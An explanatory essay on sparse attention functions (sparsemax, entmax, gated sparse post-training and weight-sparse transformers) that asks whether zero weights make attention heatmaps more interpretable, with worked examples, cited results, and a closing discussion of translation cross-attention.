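Softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that often does. Sparsemax treats the scores of a step as a point in space and returns the nearest point on the probability simplex, the set of all rows whose weights are at least 0 and sum to 1:

sparsemax(z) = the row p on the simplex with the smallest ‖p − z‖²

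For three words, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one word, and along each edge one word has a weight of zero. The nearest point often lies on an edge or at a corner, which is where the exact zeros come from. To compute it, a program subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

It picks the τ that makes the weights sum to 1.

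*Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins, 2018) gives an example with three source words that score 1.2, 0.8 and −0.2. If all three kept some weight, τ would be (1.2 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 1)/3, or about 0.27. The third score is below that, so the third word must get zero weight. With two words left, τ is (1.2 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and subtracting it from their scores gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

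Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax, called entmax. A number α sets how sparse the result is:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

α-entmax is the same as sparsemax when α = 2 and approaches softmax as α approaches 1. With α = 1.5, the program halves each score, subtracts the threshold (here −0.197) and squares the result.

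| Score | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

The third word's score would have to fall to −0.4 for 1.5-entmax to give it a weight of exactly zero, whereas sparsemax does so at any score up to 0.5. A word receives all the weight in the row if it scores at least 1 above the next-highest word under sparsemax, or at least 2 above under 1.5-entmax.

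The reader loses some information when weights are zero. A softmax row lets the reader work out every difference between the scores, but a zero in a sparsemax row shows only that the word scored at or below the threshold, not how far below.

### Sparse attention in translation

Malaviya and colleagues wanted to stop recurrent translation models from dropping and repeating words. Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the BLEU score from 29.51 to 29.73 for German to English, from 20.36 to 21.28 for Japanese and from 29.67 to 29.97 for Romanian. Dropped words stayed at 5.9 per cent for German.

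A second version, constrained sparsemax, limits the total attention each source word can receive to roughly the number of output words it should account for. This reduced dropped words in German to 5.2 per cent and the score for repetitions from 3.37 to 2.67.

The credits complicate the picture, though. Suppose each of the three words above has a credit of 1. The first step uses 0.7 and 0.3. If the next scores are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, plain sparsemax would return 0.4, 0.6 and 0, but the first word has only 0.3 left, so the row becomes 0.3, 0.7 and 0. At the third step, the third word must take the entire weight, whatever the scores are. A heatmap would show a bright cell, just as if the model had strongly preferred that word. (Malaviya and colleagues also appended a token with unlimited credit, in effect a deliberate attention sink, so real rows have a way out.)

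Peters and colleagues found that, on German-to-English validation sentences, softmax gave weight to every source position, 24.25 on average, while 1.5-entmax gave weight to 5.55 and sparsemax to 3.75. About 77 per cent of the 1.5-entmax weights and 85 per cent of the sparsemax weights were therefore exactly zero. For a 24-word sentence with a 24-word translation, a plot that draws a line for every nonzero weight would need about 133 lines with 1.5-entmax or 90 with sparsemax, instead of 576 with softmax.

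Their 1.5-entmax models had the best BLEU score in all six directions tested, for example 30.15 against 29.12 for Romanian to English. Attention probably contributed little to this, because the models also used entmax to choose the output words, and accuracy hardly changed when the team varied α in the attention alone. Sparse output also helps with debugging. On a simpler task, inflecting single words, beam search covered every output with a probability above zero in 87 per cent of validation cases, which rules out search errors like the one that lost "dark" in those cases.

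In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) applied entmax to the Transformer, with an α between 1 and 2 learned separately for each head. Across four language pairs, their sparse models scored from 0.13 BLEU points below softmax to 0.91 above it. Training ran at 75 per cent of the softmax speed with learned α, and at 90 per cent with α fixed at 1.5.

Many heads stayed fully dense although training allowed them to become sparse, and cross-attention ended up denser than the encoder's self-attention. A picture of cross-attention from this model could still need pruning. One encoder head learned an α of only 1.05, which is almost softmax, yet it put 99.5 per cent of its weight on the question mark when it processed a question word. A similar head in the ordinary softmax model put 98.5 per cent there, so a clear pattern doesn't require exact zeros.

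Averaging heads also undoes much of the sparsity, because a word has zero weight in the average only if every head gives it zero. The heads in the sparse models differed from one another more than those in the softmax model, which makes this worse.

### Zero weights and influential words

Much of this work assumed that sparse weights identify the few words a model relied on. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with recurrent and Transformer classifiers on two sentiment tasks (IMDb and SST) and one topic classification task (20News). In these models, attention combines internal states, one for each input word.

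The team first tested how closely each state was tied to any single word. They used gradients to estimate every input word's influence on a state, then computed the normalised entropy of that influence, which rises as more words share it. Average entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. In a 100-word text, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to equal influence from about 28 words.

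They then compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and of the states. The table shows average rank correlations, with importance measured by gradients.

| Model | IMDb, words | IMDb, states | 20News, words | 20News, states | SST, words | SST, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
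| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

In almost every case, sparsemax made attention weights a better indicator of which states were important, but it generally did not do the same for words. Some of the improvement for states follows from the arithmetic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the context vector and so has no importance by either measure.

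A zero weight removes a state from the sum, but the word at that position may still affect the output through other states. In a review that contains "not good", for example, the encoder may include information about "not" in the state at "good", and the classifier may then give "good" a weight of 1 and "not" a weight of 0. Removing the state at "not" would change nothing, but removing the word before the encoder runs could reverse the classification. The sparse heatmap would highlight only "good" in a review classified as negative.

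Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity might even encourage this kind of mixing. In a related experiment, they pushed a recurrent IMDb model towards very different attention weights. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when they froze the rest of the model, but a new model trained with such weights from the start reached 90 per cent, the same as the original. The encoder can apparently rearrange its information to suit very different attention patterns.

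Across both importance measures (gradients and removing words one at a time), the correlation between attention and word importance was lower under sparsemax in seven of twelve comparisons and higher in five. This supports the claim that sparsity does not improve the correlation. The suggestion that sparsity makes it worse rests mainly on IMDb, where the correlation tended to fall as the team increased λ, the sparsity setting of a related function.

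One of their results is hard to use because their conclusion doesn't match the correlation they report. They found that λ correlated negatively with the entropy of the words' importance, and conclude that sparser attention spread importance over more words. But they define λ so that larger values mean sparser attention, so a negative correlation would mean the opposite. They also mention a contrary study by Treviso and Martins, in which sparse attention helped to explain decisions.

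Translation may differ from classification, but Ferrando and colleagues found that translation encoders also mix information between words. Moradi and colleagues used an entropy penalty to sharpen attention in translation models, but this did not raise the stress-test scores either, although their models still used softmax.

### Removing attention links from a trained language model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained language model and train it further to use as few attention links as possible. They give each pair of tokens a gate with a value of 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and multiply the pair's softmax weight by that value. The query and key determine how likely the gate is to be open.

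Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. The penalty on open gates gradually grows when the loss is under the target and eases when the loss rises above it. The sparse models also learn to imitate the original model's predictions.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each training text | 64 | 512 |
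| Attention links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss of the original | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Both sparse models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A rise of 0.02 in loss makes the correct next token about 2 per cent less probable on geometric average, and a rise of 0.04 makes it about 4 per cent less probable, so performance falls only slightly.

In these models, the gates act after the softmax and nothing rescales the result, so a row of attention weights can add up to less than 1. If only the first gate is open in a softmax row of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, the model uses 0.52, 0 and 0. The model doesn't use the other 0.48, so a visualisation tool that rescaled the row to 1.00 would misrepresent the weights. In the sparse GPT-2, a head has on average fewer than ten links for a 64-token text, so most rows are blank.

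The second oddity is that a word with a closed gate still counts in the softmax denominator. Removing the second word entirely would raise the first word's weight from 0.52 to 0.80. A drawing of only the open links therefore leaves out a small influence. Sparsemax doesn't have this problem, because removing a word with zero weight doesn't change the other weights.

The sparse GPT-2 largely lost its attention sink, as other models with gates did. In its later layers, attention to the first token dropped to about zero.

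Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, meaning the smallest set of components that accounts for a behaviour. They ranked components by swapping in values from a prompt with a different correct answer, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the original correct answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For copying a string of letters, the number of heads needed in GPT-2 fell from 61 to 9. The drop in heads is more informative than the drop in links, which is partly due to the sparse models having so few links in the first place.

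Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to trace. The graphs by Ameisen and colleagues show that one feature influenced another but not which heads carried the influence. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original.

### Sparse parameters

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead made the model's learned parameters sparse. These parameters, not attention weights, are the "weights" in the title of their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand is nonzero.

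The models are small and are used to complete Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well, and froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

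Two of these circuits show how little an attention heatmap may reveal even when researchers understand the mechanism. In the first, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its heatmap would show the same bright cell on the opening mark whether the mark was single or double, because the information that decides the answer would be in the value vector, which the heatmap doesn't display.

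The second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. One head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, which lets it compute the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head tests whether this average is high enough for a nested list. The disparity filter would blank the first head's rows, although the model uses their even spread to compute the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

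Later work both supports and questions these results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model describe when each parameter matters, and accepted a description only if it also held on new text. Descriptions passed for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero parameters in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. They sampled only the layers between attention steps, so the result doesn't directly cover attention. A 2026 post titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main findings of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations. The method carries this risk because a search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that the full model doesn't normally rely on. Gao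 and colleagues also call freezing components at their averages an imperfect test of faithfulness.

### What carries over to cross-attention

The language models in these studies are decoder-only, so the results concern self-attention. The gates of Draye and colleagues need only queries, keys and values, so a developer could add them to cross-attention unchanged. I doubt that a translation model would work with 0.4 per cent of its links, since most content words need a link to at least one source word, and cross-attention stayed fairly dense when Correia and colleagues made its sparsity learnable. But most of NLLB-200's cross-attention goes to special tokens, and gates could probably remove those links with little harm to the translation. The row for "gentlemen" might then be blank, which would be easier to interpret than a thick line to a full stop.

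Sparsity in every layer could also help with the problem that Meister and colleagues found. Their recurrent encoders could mix words freely, whereas sparse post-training penalises links in all layers, including any link that moves "not" into the state at "good". In a Transformer, only attention moves information between positions. If every layer used sparsemax or entmax and no chain of links led from a source word to an output word, deleting that source word, with the other positions kept as they were, could not change the prediction. Few attention visualisations could support such a strong claim, but the reader would have to trace links through the encoder as well as the cross-attention, and Draye and colleagues did not test whether their sparse weights identify influential words any better.

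### A different model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention training. The extra computing is modest, at one to two weeks on a single processor for the two models above. More importantly, fine-tuning produces a different model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2, 40 to 50 per cent overlapped. For individual links, the overlap was only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads paired at random. The two models make similar predictions but mostly through different links. The team regards this as expected, since they wanted a simpler mechanism rather than a copy of the original.

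This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know why a particular system lost the word "dunkel", because the sparse version might translate the sentence correctly or lose the word for another reason. Gao and colleagues are trying to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they edited the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second such edit had a weaker effect, and the team calls the work preliminary. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability.

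The objection does not apply if people use the sparse model itself. A developer who is about to train a translation system can use entmax, which reduces training speed by 10 to 25 per cent with little or no loss in quality and produces heatmaps with far fewer cells to read. For a system that already exists, it makes more sense to draw contributions and run stress tests on the original model.
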